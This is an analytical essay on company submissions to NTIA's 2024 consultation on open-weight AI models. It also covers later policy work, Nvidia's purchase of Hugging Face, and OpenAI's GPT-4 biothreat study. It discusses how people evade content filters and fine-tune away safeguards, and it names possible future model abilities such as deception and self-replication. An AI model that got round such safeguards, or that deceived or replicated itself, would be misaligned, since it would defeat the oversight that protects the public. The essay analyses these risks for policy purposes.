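Hugging Face considered most risks of open-weight models similar to those of other software. It was much more forthcoming than Meta about sexual images made without consent, which it called the most serious and pressing risk of new foundation models, partly because openness made a difference. It said that the most worrying models fall far below the proposed thresholds for dual-use models, and that a group with moderate resources could train one from scratch. A rule built around the executive order's category would therefore miss a harm already happening. But this is not evidence about whether a much larger open model might help someone make a pathogen, and Hugging Face mentioned biosecurity only in passing.

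The submission included a test for when open weights are riskier than an API. Three conditions must hold:

1. the misuse requires fine-tuning that the API does not offer;
2. software can easily recognise the malicious output as malicious;
3. the safeguards on the API withstand basic evasion.

The second condition explains why openness may matter little for malware. If a filter cannot distinguish an attacker's code from a legitimate programmer's, an API operator cannot stop the attacker either. Sexual images of a particular person are different, because making them often requires fine-tuning a model on that person's photographs, and a filter can usually detect the result.

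The third condition is a problem for Hugging Face's own view. As an example of evasion, Hugging Face cited the fake nude images of Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024, which people made by getting around a closed product's content filter. Under a strict reading of the test, open weights would then add no risk for the harm that Hugging Face considered most pressing. The test works better if the conditions are matters of degree, because a filter that stops nine attempts in ten still protects people even though a determined user can get around it.

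Hugging Face's claims about state propaganda were weaker. It argued that governments would probably build their own models, and that language models do not always make disinformation cheaper. It cited Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology for the second point. But Musser estimated that a model saves propagandists money even if only about a quarter of its output is usable. He also found that monitoring by an API operator does little to raise propagandists' costs when they can switch to an open model, and that even governments running many campaigns would gain little by training their own models.

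### Safeguards in the model and around it

Developers train some safeguards into a model. Others, such as filters, request limits and account blocks, belong to the service around it, so people who download the weights do not receive them. Hugging Face described training against misuse as useful friction with limited robustness. It said filters are easy to bypass, can block good-faith researchers, and can treat minority groups unfairly. It put more hope in "safety by design", meaning the choices a developer makes about data and purpose before and during training. The BigCode project, which Hugging Face helped to lead, removed known malware from the training data for its programming model, StarCoder 2, so that the model would be harder to adapt for writing malware. BigCode also developed ways to strip personal information from its data.

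Careful data selection has a clear advantage over a filter because a user cannot simply switch it off, but fine-tuning can put the missing material back. Hugging Face replied that an attacker would first have to assemble a harmful dataset, and that limiting access to such datasets adds protection. That may work for rare material, but malware samples are not hard to find. The company gave no measurement of how much extra effort the StarCoder 2 precaution requires from an attacker, so its case for safety by design rests on plausible reasoning and examples of good practice.

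### What a host can do about a harmful model

A host can attach a warning to a model, point users to a safer one, require them to apply for access, or remove the model. Hugging Face thought these measures could reduce availability "drastically". By contrast, it said, a closed developer can delete a model from its servers but may hesitate if a popular product depends on it.

Hugging Face had used these powers to restrict GPT-4chan, a language model whose training led it to produce harassing text, and to act against models that imitated a person's voice or likeness without consent. But a host cannot control torrents, which let users pass files directly between their own computers. In March 2024, xAI released the weights of its Grok model by torrent, posting the link on X.

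Hugging Face's main rules applied to the people who uploaded models. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) made them solely responsible for their content and let the company remove anything at its discretion. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent a core value in moderation. The company also required documentation for any model or dataset with more than 10,000 downloads, but that threshold does little to prevent abuse, since someone can make fake nudes of a classmate after downloading a model once.

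When NTIA asked about safety standards, Hugging Face replied that "use and utility are contextual". Elsewhere in the submission, it explained that it had based past decisions on a model's type, data, design and documentation as well as its test results, because tests alone don't capture the social setting. This is a reasonable way to judge a model built to harass people, but it is less helpful for a general-purpose model that is also good at finding software flaws, which was the kind of model the executive order was meant to address.

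Case-by-case judgment can also be uneven. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company took down models that made the Chinese president appear to sing but left up similar ones of President Biden. Hugging Face's submission contains no figures on how many complaints it received, how many models it removed, or how often people had downloaded them before removal. Such figures could have answered doubts about its consistency, and no other commenter could have supplied them for the Hub.

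### Why evaluators need weights

Hugging Face's best evidence concerned research, where it could cite experiments, including several of its own. Its claims about open successors and content moderation relied on individual cases. Researchers have to run a model on hardware they control to measure its energy use. They may also need the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, which many APIs hide, to find out whether it has memorised private data. Hugging Face had used open models, on which repeated trials were cheap, to develop tests for bias in image generators, and had then applied those tests to commercial systems.

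Results from an API can also be misleading, because the provider may replace the model or rewrite a user's prompt without saying so. Even with open models, scores on well-known benchmarks vary with small details of how a tester runs them, as Hugging Face learned from its public leaderboard of open language models.

This evidence strongly supports giving researchers the weights of some capable models. It is weaker support for letting everyone download them, since researchers could do most of this work under gated access. A defender of open release could answer that gatekeepers exclude critics and that gated weights leak, as LLaMA's did.

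### What Hugging Face asked the government to do

Like Meta, Hugging Face rejected computing power as a sufficient measure of risk, but it thought evaluations were still too immature to replace it. It proposed that developers start by voluntarily disclosing which repeatable evaluations they had run. It preferred these evaluations to red-teaming, whose results are hard for outsiders to check.

Hugging Face was more willing than Meta to accept obligations. It wanted strong transparency requirements for all commercial products, and extra scrutiny, including cybersecurity audits, for models that run on very large amounts of cloud computing. It also thought government should treat widely sold and widely shared models alike. These rules suited Hugging Face's business, since they would have burdened closed developers with many customers far more than a research group that uploads a model to the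 Hub. They also had a sound rationale, because a flaw in a product with a hundred million users can do harm whether or not its weights are public.

Hugging Face asked for rules and for funding, especially for evaluation research and public computing that academics could use. It thought the United States should make one organisation accountable for AI metrics and standards, as the European Union had done with its AI Office, and suggested NIST. The Open Source Initiative identified best-practice standards and safety by design as the company's main requests.

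### Policy work after 2024

After President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, Hugging Face no longer had to defend open weights against restrictions that might follow from it. Hugging Face lists nine further submissions to the US government and Congress between March 2025 and March 2026, on subjects such as technical standards, science funding and the security of AI agents.

The most general of these submissions went to the White House in March 2025 for its AI Action Plan. Hugging Face (2025) now described itself as a "U.S. company", dropping its earlier reference to France, and presented open models as a source of American leadership, cheaper adoption and security. It still treated openness as a matter of degree, distinguishing "open-weight" models, which an agency can run on computers cut off from the internet, from "maximally open" ones, whose data and training process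 investigators can also examine. It again asked for public computing, better evaluations and a strong role for NIST. But it did not mention the duties of hosts or sexual images made without consent, which it had called the most pressing risk a year earlier.

The submission also made a stronger version of the earlier claim that open models had caught up, but its examples were shaky. It said in one passage that OlympicCoder, a Hugging Face model, beat Anthropic's latest Claude model at mathematics, and in another that it beat the same model at coding. The submission also rated OLMo 2 equal to OpenAI's o1-mini, although the Allen Institute for AI, which built OLMo 2, had claimed only that it outperformed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

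Hugging Face's main economic figure also needs care. In both submissions, the company cited an estimate that open-source software cost about $4 billion to create and is worth $8.8 trillion to its users, and in 2025 it turned this into a 2,000-fold multiplier on investment. The $8.8 trillion is what companies would have to spend if each wrote the software for itself. It shows how much they save by sharing code, but it does not predict the return on further investment, especially in model weights.

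### The hosting rules and Nvidia's purchase

The Hub's current content policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas's archive page, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, last captured it on 21 October 2026. The policy bans sexual content that involves minors, is used for harassment, or is created without explicit consent. Hugging Face can remove content or suspend accounts, and users can appeal. One clause requires uploaders to take steps beforehand to minimise the risk that others will use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists this as a duty on Australian users, though the sentence it quotes has no such limit. According to ConductAtlas, the rules don't require uploaders' models to pass a test for dangerous abilities. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* similarly bans projects designed for or promoting such abuse, and GitHub judges each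 project in context.

Hugging Face has struggled to enforce its consent rule. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had copied thousands of models to the Hub from Civitai, another model-sharing site. Many of these can also produce harmless pictures, so their presence alone does not prove a breach. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes clearer cases, in which dozens of models had file names advertising pornography of female celebrities. A host could have found those by reading the file names, without testing the models. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes in *Hugging Face* that a partner company scans models on the Hub for malicious code, which protects people who download the models but not the people depicted in their output.

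In September 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the Hub had more than 3 million models and 18 million users. He promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. According to *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), by Inside the Suits, which tracks corporate promises, Nvidia's regulatory filing repeats most of these assurances, but the one about chips rests on Huang's word.

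Jensen Huang resigned in November, and Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, pledged to keep working for open-source AI. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is due to close in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI.

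The purchase has not yet changed the hosting rules. Huang's assurances dealt with chips, clouds and access, and he mentioned safety only as something Nvidia's engineers could help improve. In 2024, Hugging Face told NTIA that outside scrutiny should come from organisations with no ties to a model's developer. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on the Hub and is, by Huang's account, its largest contributor. Ownership therefore matters for moderation too, because once the sale closes, Nvidia will own the company that decides which of its rivals' models to restrict or remove.

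## Microsoft, GitHub and Google: companies that release open weights and sell closed models

Microsoft and Google sold closed models and gave smaller ones away, whereas Meta did not sell access to its models in 2024 and Hugging Face mostly distributed other developers' work. Microsoft offered OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and had published the weights of Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Microsoft's GitHub, a website where more than 100 million developers share code, sold Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on OpenAI's models. Google published the first two Gemma models on 21 February 2024, five days before NTIA published its questions, and kept its stronger Gemini models closed.

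All three companies wanted NTIA to protect open models from broad restrictions and accepted that future models might need more care, but they disagreed about how strict that care should be.

Microsoft and Google gave up little by taking this position. Microsoft's Phi-2 and Google's Gemma had fewer than 10 billion parameters, too few to count as dual-use foundation models, so a rule for that category would not have covered them. It might have covered the largest Llama 2 model, which had 70 billion. NTIA's July 2024 report to the President, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, named Microsoft and Google among the developers that had released open models, "though not always their most advanced models". NTIA also warned that small models may come to match larger ones, which makes size a poor guide to danger.

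### Available to whom, and on what terms

Microsoft (2024) asked NTIA to stop using "open" on its own, because people use it to mean both availability, which concerns who can get a model's weights, data and code, and "open source", which concerns what the licence lets them do afterwards. Microsoft argued that a rule meant to stop dangerous models from spreading should depend on availability, while a rule meant to encourage innovation by exempting freely licensed models from some duty should depend on the licence.

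This distinction is clearer than Meta's description of openness as a single spectrum, and it works well on real models. Llama 2, for example, was widely available but not open source. Microsoft added that a model could count as widely available even if nobody had published its weights, as long as typical users had the data, code and money to train it themselves.

Microsoft recommended a draft definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit it disclosed sponsoring, but described the definition inconsistently. In one passage, Microsoft wrote that the definition required a developer to publish the training data. In its table of the components needed to meet the definition, it listed code, architecture and weights but no data.

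Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), by contrast, uses "open" and "widely available" to mean the same thing. NTIA's report ended up closer to Google's usage, applying "open foundation model" to any dual-use foundation model whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence.

The wording also mattered for export law. American export rules generally do not cover "published" technology, which Microsoft took to mean technology that anyone can get without limits on distribution. Some developers use licences, such as OpenRAIL, that forbid certain harmful uses. Microsoft feared that models under these licences might not count as published, so trying to prevent misuse could bring a developer under future export controls. This risk was uncertain, because a limit on use is not obviously a limit on distribution. Still, NTIA could reduce it with little effort by agreeing definitions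 with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. GitHub also asked for shared definitions.

### What Microsoft said open weights are good for

Microsoft listed conventional benefits. It said that companies save money by reusing components, competitors and outside contributors improve those components, students learn by taking part, and researchers can review and reproduce each other's results. It also said that open projects help with safety, because developers train models to filter content or detect malicious use of other AI systems, and share software that automates security tests.

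Microsoft gave little evidence about AI models in particular. It cited a study of the value of open-source software and said it believed the same would be true of open-source AI. It named one of its own open models, Phi-2, as an example of a small model outperforming much larger ones, to argue that evaluators should review their tests regularly. It did not describe what anyone had done with Phi-2.

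In footnotes to its submission, Microsoft disclosed its ties to the Open Source Initiative, the Partnership on AI and two other groups concerned with AI safety. The submission did not mention OpenAI, whose closed models competed with open ones for Microsoft's customers.

### Microsoft's exception for weapons

For most risks, Microsoft wanted developers to identify which feature of a release creates the danger. Whoever runs a model with public weights takes on responsibility for the results, whereas the developer shares that responsibility when people use the model through an API. If a danger grows with the number of users, the developer can release the model in phases and watch for problems while few people have it. Microsoft also considered marginal risk, arguing that the number of people who can download a model matters little if it is no more dangerous than information already on the internet.

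Phased release works well for access through an API, which a developer can withdraw. It protects less well if the early phases involve sharing the weights, as the LLaMA leak showed. Microsoft did not distinguish between these two cases.

Microsoft then made an exception for models that could help someone create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reasoned that wider distribution mainly raises the probability of harm, and that if the harm would be catastrophic, even a low probability may justify strict controls. It therefore thought the same policy made sense whether a few people or millions had the model. The responsible agency, such as the Energy Department for nuclear weapons, would define the dangerous capabilities. The government could then require a licence for a model that had them, or for the computing environment running it, and might restrict the model's export.

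Neither Meta nor Hugging Face had proposed anything so strict. The rule would apply equally to closed models, including those Microsoft sold. But a cloud company can apply for a licence for its data centre, while a stranger who has downloaded the weights will not apply for one. Licensing would therefore amount to a ban on publishing the weights of such a model. Microsoft did not spell out this consequence, and wrote only that these capabilities "could" trigger such duties.

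Microsoft suggested that, before release, developers could test a model on WMDP, a benchmark that uses questions about hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge as a proxy for dangerous ability. If the results were worrying, they could consider "unlearning", further training meant to remove the knowledge. Microsoft also mentioned research on "self-destructing" models, which are designed to be hard to retrain for harmful purposes. NTIA concluded in July that technical understanding of how well different safeguards work was still limited.

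For the most capable models, Microsoft said that government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group it had helped to found, could develop scientifically valid ways to tell when a model is dangerous enough that the distribution of its weights must be limited. It did not suggest a threshold. It also wanted developers to prepare for failures, including the theft of an advanced model by a foreign state, and pointed to the shared systems that software companies use to report and fix security flaws. Microsoft did not mention that it and OpenAI had shut down accounts linked to state hackers, which OpenAI described in its own submission.

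Apart from the exception for weapons, Microsoft preferred rules on conduct to rules on models. It thought that directly regulating open-source development would be difficult and would probably hamper research. The government could instead ban harmful uses, such as making sexual images of people without their consent, and regulate high-risk uses whether or not the model is open. The government could also set safety requirements for the AI systems that agencies buy, as President Biden had done for software security in 2021.

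### Consulting open-source communities

Microsoft wanted officials to ask open-source communities how a policy would affect them, and to adjust the policy if it would do too much harm to research and innovation. Its main reason was that projects vary widely, so a rule that a company's legal department can handle may stop a group of volunteers.

Microsoft proposed extending the government's existing work on open-source cybersecurity to AI. The White House had set up an Open-Source Software Security Initiative, and the government's cybersecurity agency had a section for open source. Open-source developers also took part in a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Microsoft wanted the Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others, to help open-source developers and academics adopt guidance on responsible design.

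Microsoft sensibly asked NTIA to engage with "representative" communities but did not say how to choose them. The developers of a medical model and those of an image generator that people use to make fake nudes might both call themselves open source, but they would give officials very different advice.

### GitHub's test for restrictions

GitHub (2024) wanted regulators to weigh empirical evidence of marginal risk against the benefits of open weights. It expected this evidence to come from the AI Safety Institute, companies reporting under the executive order and independent researchers. It concluded that the marginal risk known at the time did not justify government restrictions.

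GitHub documented the benefits in more detail than Microsoft, especially for research:

- For safety research, it cited two researchers who credited open models with advances in understanding how language models work internally. One had written a social media post and the other a blog post, so this was informed opinion, not a measurement.
- For efficiency, it cited QLoRA, a method that lets people fine-tune large models on much cheaper hardware. This was its best example, because the method requires access to the weights.
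- For community projects, it cited BigScience, the international research collaboration that built BLOOM.
- For other disciplines, it cited an OECD report on AI in science and a paper on language models in economics. Both concern the usefulness of AI in general, and a closed model could serve many of the same purposes.
- For reproducibility, it cited a critique of OpenAI by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They had objected when OpenAI announced at short notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that many academic papers had used. Codex had also powered the first version of GitHub's Copilot.

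GitHub also suggested that limiting training data might make models safer, but it cited a paper on a different subject, which showed that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that "B is A".

The main objection to GitHub's test, which NTIA pointed out, is that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after a dangerous model had been released. With open weights, a regulator that waited for proof of harm could act only against later models.

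GitHub wanted the government to say which abilities and test scores might count against open release, and it suggested staged release for models that represent a new paradigm. It also wanted the tests to be public, so that small developers could check their own models and outsiders could check the case for restrictions. GitHub noted that leading developers had published some of their evaluations, but not the ones they used to argue that open models might need restricting.

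### Reckless and malicious use

GitHub divided the harms from AI into two kinds, one of which was reckless use, such as trusting a biased model to make decisions or deploying a model where it does not work. GitHub argued that open weights do not add to this risk and may reduce it, because users can examine the model and read its documentation. This is only partly right, because a company may keep running an old, flawed copy.

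GitHub conceded that open models pose marginal risks of malicious use, such as fraud, hacking, harassment and help with weapons, because users can run them without filters or monitoring. The size of the risk depends on the attacker. GitHub thought that states could build their own powerful models, and cited models with more than 100 billion parameters trained with government support in the United Arab Emirates and China. Individuals and non-state groups might not be able to, so an open model could make a real difference to them.

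GitHub relied on what it called societal resilience. It expected many people of varying skill to misuse open models, and it expected their attempts to teach the public and give companies a reason to improve their defences. It compared this to software security, where states find it harder to hoard secret flaws when many independent researchers are also looking for them.

The comparison does not hold for harms that no fix can undo. Greater public awareness does not help someone whose classmates share fake sexual images of her, and a single successful attack with a pathogen could be catastrophic. GitHub wrote that similar arguments apply to misinformation and other malicious uses, but did not make the case for any of them.

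GitHub made a stronger argument about how many people can misuse a model. Few people can fine-tune one, more can write a program that runs one, and far more can use a finished app. GitHub therefore wanted close scrutiny of apps and services that make models easy to use, particularly those that produce deepfakes, whether the underlying model is open or closed. Regulators can also find the operator of a popular app more easily than someone running a model at home. But open weights are one reason these apps are so easy to build.

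GitHub hosted the files of open models but stressed that it did not let people run the models on its site. That changed in August 2024, when it launched GitHub Models, where developers can try open models such as Llama 3.1 and closed ones such as GPT-4o.

### How GitHub differed from its owner

NTIA quoted Microsoft and GitHub in the same footnote as evidence that commenters generally agreed on marginal risk. Both accepted the concept but used it differently. Microsoft treated marginal risk as one consideration in a developer's own assessment of a release, and made an exception for weapons. GitHub used it as a test the government must pass before it restricts anything.

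The two submissions are compatible because GitHub's conclusion was about the evidence in March 2024, while Microsoft's exception was about abilities that future models might have. A government could follow both by leaving current models alone and defining in advance the abilities that would require a licence. But the submissions differ in emphasis. GitHub never suggested licensing models, and it devoted several pages to the benefits of sharing without restrictions.

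Their businesses may explain some of this. GitHub depends on developers being able to publish and reuse code freely. Microsoft also sells computing and closed models to large organisations, and it could meet licensing requirements more easily than most developers.

GitHub was also firmer about licences, arguing that bans on harmful uses are often ambiguous, that different licences can conflict, and that developers rarely have the means to enforce them. Such bans don't stop criminals, but they may deter honest companies from using the model. GitHub also objected to licences that let people improve a model but not compete with its owner, citing Llama 2 and Falcon 180B. Its position on licences put it at odds with Meta and with Google, which had just released Gemma under a licence that listed forbidden uses.

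### Google's six reasons for caution

Google believed that the benefits of many open models still outweighed the risks. Its account of the risks was nevertheless the most detailed of the three. It gave six reasons why open weights are riskier than closed ones. Three were the familiar points that a developer cannot withdraw the weights, prevent malicious fine-tuning or apply central filters. Google also gave three less obvious warnings:

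- Attackers can hide malicious code in a shared model, and flaws can pass into models that others build on it.
- Some abilities may become apparent only after wide release, when it is too late to reconsider.
- Many separate releases may add up to a danger that no single developer has assessed, for example when people combine several models.

Assessing a model's marginal risk on release day is not enough, because the model may gain abilities later. Google cited research by Tom Davidson and colleagues on ways to improve a model after training, such as better prompts, access to tools and fine-tuning. Most of the methods they surveyed improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model that adds little risk today might therefore add much more in a year, even if the developer releases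 nothing new.

GitHub cited the same research but drew a different conclusion. It argued that officials should test whole systems and not focus too narrowly on people removing safeguards from open models, because closed models can also gain abilities from added tools. Both conclusions follow, but the research gives more reason for caution about open release, since only the developer of a closed model can respond by changing it for everyone.

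Google's warning about many separate releases is harder to use because the company did not say how to measure their combined danger and acknowledged that measuring risk across a whole system is inherently difficult.

### How Google decided to release Gemma

Google called for a "holistic" assessment before release, in which no single feature would decide the matter. It said developers should consider the model's abilities, how those might improve, which other components they plan to publish, what comparable tools already exist and what protections are available, then weigh the risks against the benefits. Google applied this approach to Gemma. A developer that decides for itself how much each factor counts could use the approach to justify almost any decision.

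To help researchers and small organisations, Google released Gemma in versions with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, so that developers could run it on a laptop or desktop computer. By the consultation deadline, outside developers had already adapted it to 15 Indian languages.

Google also had a commercial reason for releasing open weights that it did not give NTIA. Tech Brew (2024) reported that a senior Google engineer had warned in a leaked 2023 memo that open-source rivals such as Llama were "quietly eating our lunch". GitHub cited the memo as a source of the idea that companies should try to own the ecosystem around open models. Tech Brew also reported Google's claim that Gemma beat significantly larger models, including Llama 2, on some benchmarks.

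Google said it held open models to a higher standard than its closed ones because it could do less to protect them after release. It checked Gemma against standard safety benchmarks, and its staff tried to provoke harmful behaviour. It also tested whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks, and whether it could copy itself and operate without human control. In these tests, Google first fine-tuned the model to behave as badly as possible, to estimate an upper limit on what a malicious user could get out of it.

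This suits open weights much better than the refusal tests Meta described for Llama 2, because it measures what a model can do once its safeguards are removed.

Google reported no results of concern for Gemma, but it gave no scores, did not describe the tasks, and did not say what result would have stopped the release. Models this small were also unlikely to be dangerous. The release therefore shows that Google had a suitable method, but not what Google would do if the results were concerning.

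Google added a licence with a policy against harmful uses, and argued that "open" should not always mean unrestricted. The Decoder also noted these limits in its report on the submission. GitHub's objections apply to this licence, and Google acknowledged that a company gives up much of its control over a model once it shares it.

Google's other example of careful release was AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Google said it had consulted bioethicists before making AlphaFold open source, and that 1.5 million biology researchers now used it. But in May 2024, Google offered the next version, AlphaFold 3, only through a website. When it published the code six months later, it gave the weights only to academic researchers who applied for them.

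### The most capable models

Google went further than Microsoft on future models. It expected some to have abilities, such as hacking, manipulation, deception and self-replication, that justify a "presumption against" publishing their weights. It did not think current open models were close to this. Before releasing the weights of its most capable models, a developer might have to offer access through an API "for an extended period of time without major safety incidents".

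This proposal would give a developer useful information about what people try to do with a model, but less about what happens when the protections are gone, because an API keeps its filters and monitoring in place. A year without incidents on an API might mean that the model is harmless or that the filters work, and only the first is a reason to publish the weights. Google would also need its fine-tuning tests. The proposal left open how long the period should be and what would count as a major incident.

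The rule would have been easy for Google to follow because it already sold Gemini through its cloud service. A smaller developer without an API business would have had to build one before publishing a frontier model.

Google wanted governments to set limits for the most serious risks, particularly weapons, and to agree on other thresholds with developers and independent experts. In a footnote, it warned the Commerce Department against restricting releases before there were precise definitions. Until then, developers would weigh the risks and benefits themselves. In its digest, the Open Source Initiative described Google's submission as a call for rigorous assessment and a defence of open models. The digest omitted the presumption against openness and Microsoft's suggestion of licences for models with weapons-related abilities.

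Google also wanted the law to place liability as close as possible to a product's end use. A hospital that builds a chatbot on an open model knows its patients and can test the chatbot for use with them, whereas the model's developer may not know the hospital exists. Microsoft and GitHub wanted the heavier duties to fall on companies that deploy models. All three had an interest in this, because they could then share models or code without being responsible for most of what others did with them.

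The argument for placing liability at the point of use is sound for ordinary products, with one important gap. Google itself said that flaws can pass from an open model into the products built on it, and a hospital is poorly placed to find them. Google partly addressed this by saying that the original developers should still follow good safety practices. But liability at the point of use does little to deter criminals, who can run a model themselves.

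### Open releases in 2025

Microsoft and Google continued to release the weights of small models while keeping their largest commercial models closed. In January 2025, Microsoft put the weights of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on Hugging Face under the permissive MIT licence. In April it added versions trained for step-by-step reasoning, which it promoted as able to handle complex tasks on devices with limited computing power.

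Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and emphasised that it could run on a single processor. The largest version had 27 billion parameters, enough to meet the size requirement in the rescinded executive order. Google said it had tested whether Gemma 3 could help someone make harmful substances because the model had improved at science and mathematics, and that the results indicated a low risk. It had told NTIA a year earlier that such tests would become more important as open models improved.

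GitHub did not release a language model of its own. In mid-2025, Microsoft published the code of Copilot's chat extension for its Visual Studio Code editor under the MIT licence. Anyone can now inspect and modify the extension, but the weights of the closed models it uses remain unavailable.

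## OpenAI and Anthropic: test the most capable models before any release

Unlike Microsoft and Google, OpenAI had no recent open language model in March 2024. It sold access to GPT-4 and had last published a language model's weights in 2019. It still did not ask NTIA to restrict open weights. OpenAI (2024) called open weights and API access two tools for the same purpose, and argued that developers should test the most expensive models for catastrophic risks before releasing them in any form.

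It is unclear whether Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a submission. In its notes on public safety and geopolitics, NTIA quotes many commenters, including OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Anthropic's views at the time are therefore known only from its general safety policy, which did not address NTIA's questions.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2019, OpenAI feared that GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, would help people produce phishing emails, so it released the model's four sizes one at a time. OpenAI told NTIA that it felt confident enough to publish the full weights after it saw no significant misuse.

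This staged release let OpenAI stop between sizes, but the company could observe less than it could have through an API because people ran the published versions on their own machines. GPT-2 shows that a developer can publish a modest model without visible harm after a cautious start. It is little evidence of how staged release would work for a model that could do serious damage, since the damage might first appear when the largest version is already public.

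In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a much more capable model, only through an API. It gave NTIA the two reasons it had published at the time. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work, and an API would let it restrict access if people used the model in harmful ways it had not foreseen. OpenAI was franker about its commercial reasons than Google, which had left its own reasons for releasing Gemma out of its submission. But OpenAI gave no figures on how often it had used its control over GPT-3, writing only that several years of API access had taught it and others about safety and misuse.

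OpenAI had continued to publish some weights, including those of CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. It said open weights help academics study the inside of models, let people run models on their own devices, and allow creative modifications. It added that companies publish weights to build their brand, recruit staff and attract outside developers. It did not explain why it had not published GPT-3 despite these benefits. According to Hugging Face, two open models had matched GPT-3 in 2022, so the safety argument for keeping it closed had become weak.

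### The hackers OpenAI cut off

OpenAI's most concrete evidence for closed release was that it had worked with Microsoft to find and shut out several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to support their operations. The two companies announced this in February 2024 and linked the groups to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI told NTIA that it could not have disrupted the groups if it had published the weights, because they could have run the models on their own hardware.

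This is true of the accounts OpenAI closed, but the hackers may have lost little. They could switch to an open model such as Llama 2, and OpenAI itself had said in February that its models gave such groups only limited help beyond what ordinary software tools offered. The case is better evidence that a closed developer can see what attackers are trying to do, which helps defenders even when the attackers move elsewhere.

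NTIA reported OpenAI's argument, then used the same case to argue that keeping weights private does not keep state hackers away, because the hackers had used closed models although open ones were available. That point is fair, but it does not show that hackers prefer closed models. OpenAI could count only the groups that used its service, and nobody has comparable data on people who run downloaded models. NTIA mentioned elsewhere that Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal employees' login details, citing a press report of findings by the security company CrowdStrike. Meta could not have detected that use from its own records.

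The hackers may also have chosen a closed model because GPT-4 was better than any open model at the time. As open models improve, hackers give up less by using one that nobody monitors, so NTIA's 2024 observation becomes a poorer guide to their choices.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI thought that laboratory tests could not reveal every way people would use or abuse a model. It therefore favoured "iterative deployment", in which a developer gives people more capable systems step by step and learns from how they use them. Because this approach is poorly suited to catastrophic risks, OpenAI combined it with the Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules published in December 2023.

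Under these rules, OpenAI tested its models in several areas of serious risk, including cybersecurity, the ability to operate autonomously, persuasion tailored to individuals, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It rated the risk in each area as Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI told NTIA that it would not deploy a system rated High or Critical unless safeguards reduced the risk to Medium or lower, and that it would not train a system rated Critical.

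Once a model becomes dangerous, OpenAI's framework is much stricter for open weights than for an API, because its exception for safeguards only helps if the developer can enforce them. Suppose tests show that a model is High for biology. OpenAI could still sell access to it if refusals, filters and account checks reduced the risk to Medium. If it published the weights instead, it could not enforce these safeguards, so the risk would remain High and the rule would forbid the release. OpenAI did not say this explicitly, though it acknowledged that a developer releasing open weights may be unable to rely on safeguards placed around a model.

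OpenAI added that the difference had little practical effect in March 2024, because even its most capable models were not rated as especially risky. But if safeguards hardly mattered to GPT-4's rating, the framework gave OpenAI no strong reason to keep the model's weights private, as it did. It still had other reasons to do so, such as protecting its sales and watching for hackers. Google had argued that people might later find ways to make open models more dangerous, but OpenAI did not apply that argument to GPT-4.

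### The study of GPT-4 and biological threats

As an example of the framework in use, OpenAI cited its recent test of whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat. It told NTIA that the study concluded that GPT-4 "poses no significant marginal risk", but the study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), is more cautious.

OpenAI recruited 100 people. Half were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each half, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to a control group that could use only the internet and 25 to a group that could also use GPT-4. Participants received training beforehand, including advice on how to get good answers from a language model.

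The students used the standard GPT-4, which refuses many dangerous requests. The experts used a version that answered such requests directly. OpenAI kept this version under strict security and watched the experts work at a guarded site.

Participants had five hours to complete five written tasks. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, designed one for each stage of creating a threat: forming the idea, acquiring the material, producing more of it, preparing it for use, and releasing it. Each task involved a different agent so that nobody would learn a whole process. Experts scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which came from people with access to GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

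With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy score rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Their average completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI warned that the completeness gain might partly reflect the length of model-written answers, since people using only the internet may not write down every detail they find. GPT-4 did not make people faster or change how hard they found the tasks, and innovation scores were low in every group. On two of the five tasks, GPT-4 brought the students up to the level of the experts who had only the internet.

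None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI compared the groups with one-sided t-tests, which estimate how often a gain this large would appear by chance if GPT-4 made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if that probability is below 5%. But 50 tests at the 5% level would produce two or three false positives on average by chance alone, so OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. It tested each measure on each task, separately for experts and students. Five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant would make 50 tests and lower the threshold to 0.1%.

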